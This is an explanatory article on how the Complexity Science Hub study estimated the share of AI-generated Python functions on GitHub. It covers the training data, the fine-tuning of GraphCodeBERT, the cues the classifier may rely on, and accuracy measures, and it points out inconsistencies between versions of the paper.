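# How the Complexity Science Hub study detected AI-generated Python code on GitHub

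## The study and what its 29% counts

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text and code and can write both. Programmers use LLMs through tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside the editor, and ChatGPT, whose answers they can copy into their programs. It is hard to measure how much new code comes from these models, because a finished program carries no reliable mark of who or what wrote it. Surveys rely on what people report, and employees may under-report AI use to avoid being judged. Experiments usually record who had access to an AI tool, but not how much each person used it. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran 480 search queries on GitHub, the largest website for building software together, to find comments in which programmers credit an AI tool. The searches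 returned 43,628 matches in the programming language Python. This method misses programmers who use AI without crediting it in a comment.

Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs, Xiangnan Feng and Frank Neffke of the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, trained a model to tell AI-generated Python from human-written Python and ran it on six years of public contributions to GitHub. *Science* published their paper, *Who is using AI to code?*, online on 22 January 2026 and in print on 19 February. Its best-known result is an estimate that by the end of 2024, AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (small, named blocks of code) by developers in the United States.

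The researchers made the same estimate for five other countries. Complexity Science Hub's press release, *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, lists France at 24%, Germany at 23%, India at 20%, Russia at 15% and China at 12%. The order of France and Germany is uncertain, because Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) gave France 23% and Germany 24% in the summary that accompanies the paper. The institute said the share in the United States had risen from about 5% in 2022.

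Daniotti and colleagues (2026) also estimated that AI use at the 29% level is associated with a 3.6% increase in the number of contributions a developer makes per quarter, and that experienced developers account for all of that increase. They valued the additional code at $23 billion to $38 billion a year for the US economy. These estimates rely on the classifier's measure of AI use.

### Basic terms

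Programmers on GitHub save their work in commits. A commit is a set of changes to a software project, recorded with the developer's name and the date. It might correct one typing error or add a dozen files. GitHub suits a study of change over time because anyone can go back to a public project and see what its developers added in, say, the spring of 2021.

A function is a named, self-contained block of code that does one task. A programmer might write a function that takes a list of prices and returns their average, then call it by name wherever the program needs an average. The authors chose the function as their unit because it is small enough for fine-grained counting but large enough to contain a meaningful amount of code.

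The study's classifier is a model that scores each function by how likely it is to be AI-generated. Two rates describe its accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-generated functions that it labels as AI, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written functions that it labels as AI. To use invented numbers, if a classifier labels 450 of 500 AI-generated functions and 50 of 500 human-written functions as AI, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 10%. The study reports that its classifier did well on test functions not seen in training, and uses both rates to correct the share of AI-generated functions the classifier finds on GitHub.

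### From GitHub to the classifier

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) posted the paper as a preprint, a version made public before peer review, in June 2025. They posted a revision that November and published the paper in *Science* in January 2026. Sample sizes differ between the three versions. The practical details of data collection below come from the June preprint unless another version is named. The reference list of the *Science* article still includes the two main software tools used in June, which suggests that the procedure stayed broadly the same.

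The researchers first had to find out where developers live. They used GitHub's own query interface to read the optional location field in user profiles. They then compared the number of users per country with numbers they derived from internet addresses, and found a close match. This supports the country totals but does not show that each developer's stated location is right. The study excludes developers who leave the field empty.

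The authors included every US developer they could locate, a total of 100,097 in the *Science* article. To limit the amount of computing, they drew random samples for China, France, Germany, India and Russia, with 2,000 developers per country for each year from 2019 to 2024. These samples add up to 60,000, bringing the total to 160,097. The 60,000 may include some people more than once, since the same developer could be drawn in more than one year. In the June 2025 preprint, the authors described the corresponding total as "user-year observations", which fits that reading.

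Next, the researchers copied ("cloned") the Python projects to which these developers had contributed. They extracted the commits with PyDriller, a free tool that reads a project's history and returns each commit with its author, changes and code. They then pulled the functions out of the commits.

The researchers kept a function only if a commit had modified more than 80% of its lines. A 20-line function stays in if a developer changes 17 lines (85%), but not if the developer changes 16 (exactly 80%). A new function always passes because all of its lines are new. Without such a rule, if a developer corrected one line of a 20-line function from 2017 in 2024, the whole function would go to the classifier and its 19 old lines would count as code from 2024. The 80% threshold appears in the June 2025 preprint, while the main text of the *Science* article has only a general description, functions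 "created or substantially changed" by GitHub users.

### A much smaller sample in the final version

Between June 2025 and January 2026 the data set shrank considerably.

| | June 2025 preprint | *Science* article |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, all six countries | 200,000 | 160,097 |
| US developers | about 300,000 | 100,097 |
| Sample from the other five countries | 70,000 user-years | 60,000 developers |
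| Commits | 80 million | 31 million |
| Functions | 31 million | 5 million |
| US share at the end of 2024 | 30.1% | 29% |

The two versions are easy to confuse because "31 million" is the number of functions in one and the number of commits in the other. The June column is also inconsistent, since it lists 300,000 US developers but only 200,000 developers in total. Possibly 300,000 is the number of users who reported a US location, including many who never contributed to a Python project.

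The authors do not explain the reduction in the main text of the *Science* article or in the notes to their replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026). The November 2025 revision already had about 100,000 US users and 170,000 developers overall, so most of the cut in US developers happened within five months of the first preprint. The later drop from 170,000 to 160,097 is about the size of one year's sample from the five other countries. Dropping 2018 from a seven-year sample would produce that difference, although the authors do not say they did this. Corvinus University of Budapest, where Wachs teaches, still gave the total as 170,000 in its announcement *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), four days after *Science* published the paper.

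Fewer developers cannot fully explain the difference, however. The June 2025 preprint had about 39 functions for every 100 commits, and the *Science* article has about 16. Removing developers alone should have left that ratio roughly unchanged. The researchers probably also changed how they selected or counted functions, perhaps by filtering more strictly or removing duplicates, but this is a guess.

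The 29% headline estimate apparently depends little on which functions are included. The US estimate moved by about one percentage point, although five out of six functions were dropped from the data. Other results were similarly stable. The estimated AI share went from 28% to 27% among the most experienced US developers, and from 41% to 37% among newcomers to GitHub. This stability doesn't show that the classifier labels functions correctly, because both versions depend on the same type of classifier and would share its errors.

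Outsiders can check only part of this. The replication files list the US functions with a coded user identity, a function name, a date and an AI share, which is enough to recompute the averages. The authors did not redistribute the GitHub code, so anyone who wants to try a different detector on the same functions would have to collect them again.

### What the 29% is a percentage of

The 29% is a share of the Python functions that US developers created or largely rewrote in public GitHub projects. Each function counts once, regardless of length, so AI's share of lines would be higher if LLMs tend to write longer functions than people do, and lower if they tend to write shorter ones. Developers count in proportion to the number of functions they commit, so the figure is not a share of developers.

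The 29% excludes small edits, which make up a good deal of everyday programming. If someone fixes three lines in a 30-line function, the fix isn't counted, whether it was made by hand or with an AI tool. The figure also excludes code outside functions, such as settings files and short scripts that run from top to bottom. The study cannot measure AI's share of all this work, which could be higher or lower than 29%.

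The study looked only at Python, a sensible place to start because it was the most used language on GitHub in 2024, according to *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*. Python is still a minority of the code there, and Daniotti and colleagues put its share at about 17% in their economic estimates. They acknowledged that adoption may differ in other languages. They also noted that if AI raised productivity only in Python, their estimate of $23 billion to $38 billion would fall to about $4 billion to $6 billion.

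The largest gap is private code, because the authors used only public repositories and most companies keep their software in closed ones. They gave several reasons to think the result also applies to private code. Commercial software relies heavily on open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, and developers use their GitHub profiles to show employers what they can do. These points show that public code is economically important and that professionals write some of it, but not that the same people use AI equally often at work, where an employer may forbid a tool or pay for a better one.

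The authors also argue that 29% is close to the rates claimed for coding at Microsoft and Amazon. They cited press reports for those rates, so the comparison is between a measured share of functions and company claims that may count something else, such as lines. The agreement is only mildly encouraging. The study's own results also suggest that workplaces will differ. Newcomers to GitHub had an AI share of 37% and the most experienced developers 27%, so a company with mostly senior staff could have a noticeably lower share than one that hires many beginners, even if both allowed the same tools.

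Many Chinese programmers use Gitee, a rival to GitHub, and the authors warned that GitHub data may distort the estimate for China. The 12% covers only Chinese developers who work on GitHub and state their location there, and they may not be typical of programmers in the country.

### "AI writes", "substantial AI support" or "relying on AI"

Descriptions of the 29% vary, sometimes within one document. In the abstract of the *Science* article, the authors wrote that "AI writes" the functions, while in the accompanying summary they described the functions as "produced with substantial AI support". The Complexity Science Hub said in its press release headline that AI is "already writing" almost a third of new code, but used "relying on AI" in the opening lines. Neffke's university, IT:U, used the headline *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, but in the text below described AI as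 only assisting. These phrases mean different things, and the method supports some better than others.

The classifier was trained on functions written by people and functions written entirely by an LLM. It can only measure which group the finished text of a GitHub function resembles more. It has no access to the developer's chats with an AI tool or the order in which the lines were added.

If a developer asks ChatGPT for a function, renames a few variables, corrects a mistake and commits the result, the code will probably still look like LLM output, so the classifier should count it. Another developer might ask ChatGPT why a program keeps crashing, read the explanation and type a new function by hand. That developer also relies on AI, but the classifier should miss the function because it will probably look human. "Relying on AI" is therefore too broad a description of the 29%, since it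 includes the second developer, and "AI writes" is too strong because it leaves out the first developer's work.

"Produced with substantial AI support" comes closest to describing what the 29% counts. It allows for human editing but requires that the model contributed enough for its style to show in the code. The word "substantial" is imprecise, because the training examples in the June 2025 preprint include no functions that a person and an LLM wrote together. We therefore don't know how much of a function an LLM must write before the label changes, and a function with half its lines from an LLM could get either label.

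The press release headline also overstates the result by rounding 29% up to "almost one-third" and by referring to "new software code" in general rather than Python functions in public projects. The institute dated the figure to early 2025 in some places and to the end of 2024 in others. More precisely, by the end of 2024, an estimated 29% of the Python functions that US developers created or largely rewrote in public GitHub projects were produced with substantial AI support.

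## How the training examples were made

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so the researchers needed functions whose origin, human or AI, they knew. GitHub doesn't provide these labels because it doesn't record whether a developer wrote a function or got it from an AI tool.

Some programmers credit an AI tool in their comments, but these comments are of limited help in making training examples. *Where Is Self-admitted Code Generated by Large Language Models on GitHub?* (2024) reports a manual search for the words "generated by" followed by the name of a model. Programmers mostly credited ChatGPT and Copilot. The search found a total of seven Python snippets credited to three other models, CodeGen, LLaMA and CodeLlama. Credited code is also poor training data because the programmer may have edited it before committing it, and it provides no human examples.

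Daniotti and colleagues avoided both problems. They took most of their human examples from before LLMs could write useful code, and they had LLMs write the AI examples for the study.

### The human-written functions

Most of the human examples are a random sample of Python functions that developers wrote on GitHub in 2018. The researchers chose that year because capable models came later. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that it solved none of 164 Python problems. Codex, the model introduced in that paper, solved 28.8%, and a version of it later powered GitHub Copilot.

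A function from 2018 could still be machine-generated, because ordinary software can also generate code, for example by filling in templates. When Chen and colleagues collected GitHub code to train Codex, they removed files that looked auto-generated. Daniotti and colleagues don't mention doing this in their preprint, so a few of their human examples may also be machine-generated, though this is probably a minor problem.

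The age of the human-written code is a bigger problem, because the study covers code up to the end of 2024 and programming habits can change a good deal in six years. To represent later years, the researchers added functions from two test sets, HumanEval and HumanEval-X. The preprint gives the total as 4,000 human-written functions.

Chen and colleagues published HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, in July 2021 to test whether an LLM can write correct Python. GPT-3 failed all of them. Each problem consists of the opening line of a function, a description of what the function should do, a correct solution and an average of 7.7 tests. The problems were all written by hand because GitHub was already full of solutions to existing exercises, which a model might have memorized.

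HumanEval-X extends HumanEval to other programming languages. In *CodeGeeX*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) rewrote the 164 problems and their solutions by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. Together with Python this makes 820 problem-solution pairs, but the Python solutions are the ones from HumanEval, so HumanEval-X adds nothing new to a study of Python. If the Complexity Science Hub team kept both copies, some solutions may have ended up in both the training data and the test data, which would make the test slightly too easy.

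| Source | Distinct Python functions | Date of the Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Random GitHub sample | roughly 3,700 to 3,800 | 2018 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 2021 or earlier |
| HumanEval-X | none beyond HumanEval | same as HumanEval |

At most 164 of the 4,000 human functions, about 4%, are more recent than 2018. In the *Science* article, the authors describe these additions as coming from the HumanEval datasets "for the years 2022 and 2024". Zheng and colleagues released HumanEval-X in September 2022, which may explain the first date, although its Python code is older. The papers they cite for the two datasets date from 2021 and 2023, and neither explains the 2024 date. In the preprint, the authors argued that the additions cover years when AI tools were more widely available, but HumanEval came out 16 months before ChatGPT. As far as the cited sources show, the ground truth data contain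 no human-written Python from 2022 through 2024, when the estimated AI share grew from about 5% to 29%.

The HumanEval functions also differ from everyday code on GitHub. Chen and colleagues compared some of the problems to simple job interview questions. One asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and the solution is a single line. Everyday code is more likely to open files, query a database or call other parts of the same project. A classifier can therefore learn only a little from the HumanEval solutions about how developers worked in 2021, and even less about how they worked in 2024.

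If people's style drifted after 2018 towards the way LLMs write, the classifier could mistake recent human code for AI output, and the 29% would be too high. LLMs may have caused some of that drift, since programmers pick up habits from the code they read. The researchers could have reduced this risk by also sampling functions from 2019 and 2020, because GPT-3's score of zero suggests that those are almost as certain to be human-written as the ones from 2018. They could not have done the same for later years, because from 2021 on nobody can be sure that a random function on GitHub is human-written. Paying programmers to write new functions without AI would have solved this, but it would have been expensive.

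### From a human function to its AI counterpart

For the AI half of the data, the authors had LLMs write counterparts to the human functions. They used three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. The process has two steps, each with its own prompt:

1. A describing model receives the human function. The prompt asks it to explain in English what task the code solves, what input it takes and what output it gives.
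2. A writing model receives this description without the original code. The prompt asks it to write complete code for the task and to return only the code.

The authors also told the models to act as expert Python programmers. The "only the code" instruction is useful because chat models tend to add explanations that developers would not normally commit.

The following example is invented. Suppose a developer wrote this function in 2018:

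```python
def avg_pos(xs):
    t = [x for x in xs if x > 0]
    return sum(t)/len(t) if t else 0
```

The describing model might produce this text: "The function takes a list of numbers and returns the average of those greater than zero. If the list contains no positive numbers, it returns 0."

From that description, the writing model might produce:

```python
def average_of_positives(numbers):
    """Return the average of the positive numbers in a list."""
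    positive_numbers = [n for n in numbers if n > 0]
    if not positive_numbers:
        return 0
    return sum(positive_numbers) / len(positive_numbers)
```

The two functions do the same thing. Given the numbers 2, −5 and 6, both return 4. But the LLM's version has longer names, a line of documentation and a separate check for the case with no positive numbers. Both functions go into the training data, the developer's labeled "human" and the LLM's labeled "AI".

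The preprint does not give the number of AI functions. If each human function had one AI counterpart, there would be about 4,000 AI functions and 8,000 examples in all. The preprint also does not mention running the AI functions to check whether they behave like the originals. If the describing model misunderstood a function, the counterpart might do a different job, and the pair would not match even though the label "AI" would still be correct.

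### Why the authors used two LLMs

An LLM given the original function to rewrite might change very little, keeping the developer's variable names and the order of the steps. The classifier would then learn from AI examples that still carry much of the developer's style. Daniotti and colleagues wrote that using two different LLMs avoids "unnecessarily strong correlations between human code and its transcription". In the invented example, the model that writes the code never sees the name `xs`, so it has to choose its own.

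Daniotti and colleagues contrast their approach with that of *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025), which asks a single LLM, in one prompt, to explain a piece of code and then rewrite it. The comparison is a little misleading, because Ye and colleagues use the rewriting for another purpose. They rewrite the code they want to check, usually several times, and measure how much it changes. Their theory is that an LLM changes AI-generated code less than human code, because AI-generated code looks like what the LLM would write. When they needed AI-generated code to test their detector, they gave LLMs the task descriptions from two existing collections of programming problems. This is close to the second step in the Daniotti study, except that the descriptions didn't come from an LLM.

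The models probably don't need to be different, either. The authors give the writing model only the description, not the original code, so the same LLM in a fresh conversation would probably have done about as well. It therefore matters little that the authors don't say which of the three GPT models did which job.

The human code could still reach the AI-written examples through the writing model's training. LLMs learn from public code, and the functions from 2018 had been public for years when OpenAI trained these models. HumanEval is especially exposed, despite its creators' precautions. According to *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), every HumanEval prompt appears at least 43 times in public GitHub repositories. A writing model that has memorised one of these solutions could reproduce it almost word for word, and the classifier would get nearly identical code under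 opposite labels. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the effect should be small. Most ordinary functions appear in far fewer places, so a model is less likely to have memorised them.

### What the classifier can learn from matched pairs

The researchers wanted the AI functions to be "close in functionality" to the human ones, and this is the best feature of the design. If all the human examples came from web shops and all the AI examples from mathematics exercises, a classifier could label nearly every function correctly by recognising the topic. It would then fail on GitHub, where people and LLMs both write code for web shops and for mathematics. When each human function has an AI counterpart that does the same job, the classifier has to rely on how the code is written, such as the choice of names, the comments and the handling of unexpected input.

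This assumes that LLMs have a recognisable style. Ye and colleagues also assume this, and compare LLMs to experienced programmers with settled habits. But they found that code leaves less room for style than ordinary prose. They measured how hard it is to predict each token (a word, part of a word or symbol) from the text before it, and more than 70% of the tokens in code were easy to predict. In the HumanEval exercise that adds 1 to every number in a list, a person and an LLM could easily write the same line, and no classifier could then tell their solutions apart.

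Ye and colleagues deleted comments before comparing code, while Daniotti and colleagues kept them in their classifier's input. Comments give the classifier more to work with, but they may also make the result depend on something developers can easily change. Deleting an LLM's comments before committing a function may make the function look more human-written without changing what it does.

Matching by task leaves other differences between the two halves of the data. Nearly all the human functions date from 2018, while OpenAI released the three generators in 2023 and 2024. If a way of writing Python became popular in between, the classifier could treat it as a sign of AI. A GitHub function also belongs to a larger project and often relies on code elsewhere in it, whereas the writing model receives only a description and instructions to write complete code. The classifier might therefore learn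 to separate code that depends on a project from code that stands alone. The HumanEval solutions reduce both problems because they are newer and self-contained, but they make up only about 4% of the human examples.

### How developers actually use AI

Every AI example in the training data is a whole function that an OpenAI model wrote from a full description, without later edits. Much of the AI-assisted code on GitHub was not written this way.

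Using only OpenAI's models is defensible for the early part of the period because programmers often credited ChatGPT and Copilot. However, the search for comments crediting AI tools started from models named in research papers, so it could have missed a tool that was popular with programmers but not yet with researchers. The three generators also do not include Codex, the OpenAI model that originally powered Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant. The files in *Data from* show that the researchers later tried the classifier on newer models, including two from other companies.

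Autocompleted code is further from the training examples. A developer might accept two lines from Copilot, write three by hand and then accept another. Copilot also works from the code already in the file, so its suggestions may follow the developer's naming and layout. A blogger at Entropic Thoughts found that LLMs wrote comments more like those of the human programmers when they could see the existing code, although the effect was smaller than the blogger had expected. Autocompleted code is therefore probably harder to detect than the study's AI examples, but it's unclear by how much. The blogger also warned against using one fixed prompt to generate all the AI examples for a classifier. Daniotti and colleagues used the same pair of prompts throughout, which probably gave them less varied code than thousands of developers would get with their own requests.

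Conversations with a chatbot are also less tidy than the two-step process. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) covers 82,845 real conversations containing 368,506 pieces of code, or about 4.4 per conversation. A developer may use one of these, combine several or keep only part of one. The LLMs' replies were much longer than the developers' prompts, whereas in the invented example above, the description is longer than the original function. Short requests leave more decisions to the LLM, which might make its code more typical of an LLM and so easier to detect. This would partly offset the effect of later editing.

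LLMs often work from existing code. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* analysed 35,361 comments that refer to AI use and found that the most common purpose was writing new code, followed by improving existing code and then debugging. When an LLM tidies up a person's function, the result is the kind of mixed human and AI code that the training data lack.

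Other researchers regard this kind of gap as a central problem for detectors. *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?*, from the AI university MBZUAI, presents a set of detectors called Droid, which were developed on the premise that detection is robust only when the training and test data reflect how people produce code today. By that standard, the data in the Daniotti study are narrow. If the classifier misses a larger share of AI-generated functions on GitHub than among its own clean examples, the 29% estimate would be too low. The outdated human examples could make it too high, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The study did test the classifier on code from real ChatGPT conversations, but developers had not yet edited that code or worked it into a project.

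## How the classifier scores a function

A few thousand functions are too few to teach a model Python from scratch, so the researchers started from GraphCodeBERT, a model already trained on millions of functions. They trained it further to separate human-written from AI-generated code. Guo, Ren and colleagues introduced the model in *GraphCodeBERT* (2020) for tasks such as finding the function that matches a description. It converts code into vectors (long lists of numbers) rather than writing code as ChatGPT does, and other software can use these vectors to search, compare or classify code.

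### What GraphCodeBERT learned

Guo and colleagues trained the model on 2.3 million functions in six programming languages, including Python, together with their documentation. In the main training task, they picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them and had the model predict the originals. To do this well, a model has to learn how programmers usually write loops, name variables and word their comments. The collection of functions dates from 2019, so nearly all the patterns in it came from human programmers.

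The "graph" in the name is a data-flow graph, which records where each variable's value comes from. Take this three-line function:

```python
def final_price(price, discount):
    total = price - discount
    return total
```

Its data-flow graph has six entries, one for each place where a variable appears, and five arrows:

```
price (line 1)     →  price (line 2)     →  total (line 2)
discount (line 1)  →  discount (line 2)  →  total (line 2)
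total (line 2)     →  total (line 3)
```

If the programmer had called the result `x` instead of `total`, the arrows would be the same, so the graph describes what the code does regardless of the names chosen.

GraphCodeBERT takes in the comment, the code and the list of variables as one sequence. It then updates each item's vector in 12 rounds, called layers, using the vectors of other items. Tokens in the code and comment can all draw on one another, but a variable's entry can draw only on itself, its own token in the code and the entries its value comes from. Guo and colleagues also hid some of the arrows between variables during training and had the model predict them.

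One of their examples shows how the data flow graph can help. A function computes both the sum and the mean of a list and returns the sum, and its comment describes it correctly. The researchers then changed one letter so that the function returned the mean. The model put the probability that the comment still matched at 46% with data flow, just under the 50% threshold, and at 86% without it.

### Whether the study used the graph

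In the *Science* article, Daniotti and colleagues wrote that GraphCodeBERT represents a function using "its tokens, comments, and the dataflow graph of its variables". The more detailed description in their preprint names the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the maximum length, but no step that extracts a graph. A tokenizer can't extract one by itself, so Guo and colleagues first ran each function through a parser, which works out its grammatical structure, and built the graph from the result. The replication files in *Data from* also suggest that the classifier used only tokens, since the file of labelled functions has columns for the code text, the true label and the prediction, but none for data flow.

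The study probably used only the tokens, though the sources don't confirm this. If so, the sentence in *Science* describes a capability of GraphCodeBERT that the study didn't use.

The difference is probably small. When Guo and colleagues removed data flow altogether, the model's score for finding code from a description fell from 71.3% to 69.3%. They did not test detection of AI-generated code. A classifier that receives only tokens still benefits from what GraphCodeBERT learned about data flow in its original training.

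### From code to a probability

The classifier scores a function in five steps:

1. **Tokenising.** The tokenizer splits the text into tokens. The line `total = price - discount` becomes roughly `total`, `=`, `price`, `-` and `discount`, while a long or unusual name becomes several tokens. Comments stay in. The tokenizer also adds a marker at the start and another at the end.
2. **Cutting or padding.** Every input must have 512 tokens. The software cuts off the end of a longer function and fills up a shorter one with blank tokens, which the model ignores.
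3. **Computing the vector.** GraphCodeBERT's 12 layers turn each token into a vector of 768 numbers. Classifiers of this type normally keep only the vector of the start marker, which by then has drawn on the whole input.
4. **Applying the linear layer.** The authors added this part themselves. It multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results, once for "human" and once for "AI". This gives two raw scores.
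5. **Applying softmax.** This formula turns the two raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%.

Suppose the raw scores are 1.5 for AI and −0.5 for human. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the AI result by the sum of both:

P(AI) = e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^−0.5) = 4.48 / (4.48 + 0.61) = 0.88

The classifier gives this function an 88% probability of being AI-generated. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 11.5 and 9.5 would also give 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

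A function's score represents the probability that an LLM wrote it if AI-generated functions are as common as in the training data, where they probably made up about half. If the classifier is well calibrated, a score of 88% is about seven times as common among AI-generated functions as among human ones. But the study estimates that only about 5% of new US functions were AI-generated in 2022. Human functions then outnumbered them 19 to 1, so a function with a score of 88% would have had about a 28% chance of being AI-generated. A simple average of the scores would therefore overstate AI use in the early years, and the authors correct for this.

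### Functions longer than 512 tokens

If a line of Python takes about ten tokens, the classifier can process around 50 lines. Most functions are shorter than that, but the label for a longer one depends entirely on its beginning. If a developer writes the first 60 lines of a function and Copilot adds another 60, the classifier receives only code the developer wrote.

The limit should do less harm when an LLM wrote the whole function, because the LLM's style will usually show in the first 50 lines. Documentation comes at the top of a Python function, so the limit rarely removes it. The preprint does not report how many functions exceeded the limit.

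One way around this is to split code into chunks and score each one. Ispas and Nisioi (2026) did this in their entry to a competition for detecting AI-generated code, described in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*. They trained GraphCodeBERT and three similar models, and combined the chunk scores with a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme values. The Complexity Science Hub team could have done the same, though it would have needed more computing.

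### Training the classifier

Daniotti and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier, meaning they adjusted all the weights in GraphCodeBERT as well as the about 1,500 in the linear layer. GraphCodeBERT has roughly 125 million weights, going by the size that *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (2022) gives for the design behind its predecessor. Training only the linear layer would have taken the least computation, but fine-tuning also changes the vectors, so that they come to represent differences between human and AI style that did not matter for GraphCodeBERT's original tasks. Fine-tuning also makes it easier for the model to memorise a small training set.

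During training, cross-entropy loss measures how wrong each prediction is. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For the function with a score of 88%, the loss is 0.13 if an LLM wrote it and 2.13 if a person did. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so they have the largest effect on the weights.

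The authors used 80% of their ground truth data for training and the other 20% for evaluation, with these settings:

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 10 | Passes through the training data |
| Batch size | 32 | Functions scored before each change to the weights |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 (1e-5) | Size of the changes |
| Weight decay | 0.005 | A slight pull of the weights towards zero, to discourage memorising |
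| Warm-up | 1,000 steps | Period in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value |

They evaluated the classifier after every epoch and kept the version that did best.

Most of these values are ordinary. The learning rate is one-twentieth of the rate Guo and colleagues used to train GraphCodeBERT, which makes sense when the aim is to adapt a model without erasing what it has already learned.

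The learning-rate warm-up is surprisingly long. With about 8,000 examples in total, 6,400 would go to training, which makes 200 steps per epoch and 2,000 steps overall. The learning rate would then rise for half of the training, whereas a warm-up usually takes a small fraction. Perhaps the long warm-up was a cautious choice, or the dataset may have had more than one AI counterpart for each human function. Neither explanation suggests a fault in the classifier.

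### CodeBERT and GPTSniffer

Guo and colleagues started GraphCodeBERT from the weights of CodeBERT, a 2020 model trained on code and comments in the same six languages but without data-flow graphs.

The idea of turning such a model into a detector came from GPTSniffer, which Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues built on CodeBERT and described in *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?* (2023). They trained and tested it on Java, but Daniotti and colleagues mistakenly wrote in their preprint that it detects AI-written JavaScript, a different language. The error doesn't affect the study's results, because Daniotti and colleagues trained their own classifier on Python.

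GPTSniffer also learned from matched pairs. Nguyen and colleagues took 601 solutions to exercises from a Java textbook and had ChatGPT solve the same exercises. GPTSniffer correctly labelled all 240 snippets in the pairs they held back for testing. When they tested it on code from unrelated sources, it identified all 120 ChatGPT snippets but also labelled about 90 of 120 human snippets as AI.

GPTSniffer apparently learned to recognize the textbook's solutions and classified almost everything else as AI-generated. Other detectors trained on matched pairs could make the same kind of error. The Daniotti classifier should be much less prone to it because its human examples come from thousands of GitHub functions instead of a single book, but the age of those examples could still cause it.

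### The cues a classifier may use

A classifier of this kind learns its own cues during training. Researchers can't read those cues from its 125 million weights, but they can get some idea of them by removing possible cues and testing the classifier again. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with a mixture of their paired and unrelated snippets, GPTSniffer's accuracy was 94% on the original code and 96% after they removed the comments and some project-specific lines. It fell to 92% when they also removed all import lines, which name the outside code that a program uses, and to 90% without tabs and line breaks. Replacing the names of classes (larger units of Java code) made almost no difference. No single cue was essential, so a developer who only deletes an LLM's comments may not escape detection.

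In *Automatic Detection of LLM-generated Code* (2024), Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues took 20,000 Python functions from GitHub projects and had Anthropic's LLM Claude 3 Haiku write its own versions from the documentation. They compared the two sets on 22 measures, such as the number of lines and the number of decision points. The largest differences were in comments and blank lines, and Claude wrote more of both. It wrote fewer lines of actual code, with fewer decision points. A simple model given only these measures was right 82% of the time.

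The two results are compatible. Rahman and colleagues' model used only 22 numbers per function, so it depended heavily on the few that differed most between human and AI code. GPTSniffer used the full text, so it could still use other cues when the comments were removed. The Daniotti classifier also uses the full text. Comments are probably among its stronger cues, since LLMs tend to write many of them, but it likely does not depend on them alone.

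Spacing and regularity are other likely cues. *Between Lines of Code* compares human and machine code by variety of vocabulary, conciseness and "naturalness", meaning how predictable the code is. It identifies the way code is divided into segments as a critical factor in telling the two apart. The reference list of the *Science* article includes works on code readability, indentation and predictability that the main text never cites. The supplement therefore probably covers similar properties, but the main text does not identify the cues the classifier relies on.

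Some detectors also use information from outside the code. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, used 41 features, including the wording of commit messages and the structure of the proposed changes, to tell apart five AI tools that write and submit code largely on their own. The Daniotti classifier uses only the text of the function, so it cannot draw on these features, but it can be applied to code that a developer pasted from a chatbot and committed in the usual way.

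If spacing is an important cue, automatic formatters could cause false positives. Black, a popular tool that rewrites Python code in a uniform layout, came out in 2018, so few of the human training examples can have gone through it, but many functions from 2024 have. Their layout may resemble that of LLM-generated code even when a person wrote every line.

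## How accurate the classifier was in the authors' tests

Daniotti and colleagues tested the classifier on the 20% of their ground truth data that they had kept out of training. They reported a ROC AUC of 0.9643 and an average precision of 0.9685 in the June 2025 preprint. In the *Science* article, they reported a ROC AUC of 0.96 and an "Average Rate of True positives of 0.95".

These scores are high, but correcting the study's estimate requires two other rates, the TPR and the FPR. The authors define both in the preprint without giving their values, and the main text of the *Science* article doesn't give them either.

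### What the scores measure

A small invented test set shows how the measures work. It has six functions, listed from the highest score to the lowest:

| Function | Classifier's score | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | LLM |
| B | 80% | LLM |
| C | 60% | Person |
| D | 40% | LLM |
| E | 20% | Person |
| F | 10% | Person |

ROC AUC is the chance that a random AI-generated function scores higher than a random human-written one. Here, the AI function scores higher in eight of the nine AI-human pairs, all except D against C, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1. The name refers to the area under the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible cut-off between "human" and "AI".

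Precision is the share of functions labelled AI that an LLM actually wrote. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each LLM-written function, going down the list. Those values are 1 out of 1 at A, 2 out of 2 at B and 3 out of 4 at D, which average 0.92.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, while the TPR and FPR also depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, the classifier labels A, B and C as AI, so it catches two of the three AI functions and wrongly labels one of the three human ones. With a cut-off of 30%, it catches all three AI functions and still wrongly labels one human function. With a cut-off of 70%, it catches two AI functions and wrongly labels no human ones. The AUC is 0.89 at all three cut-offs.

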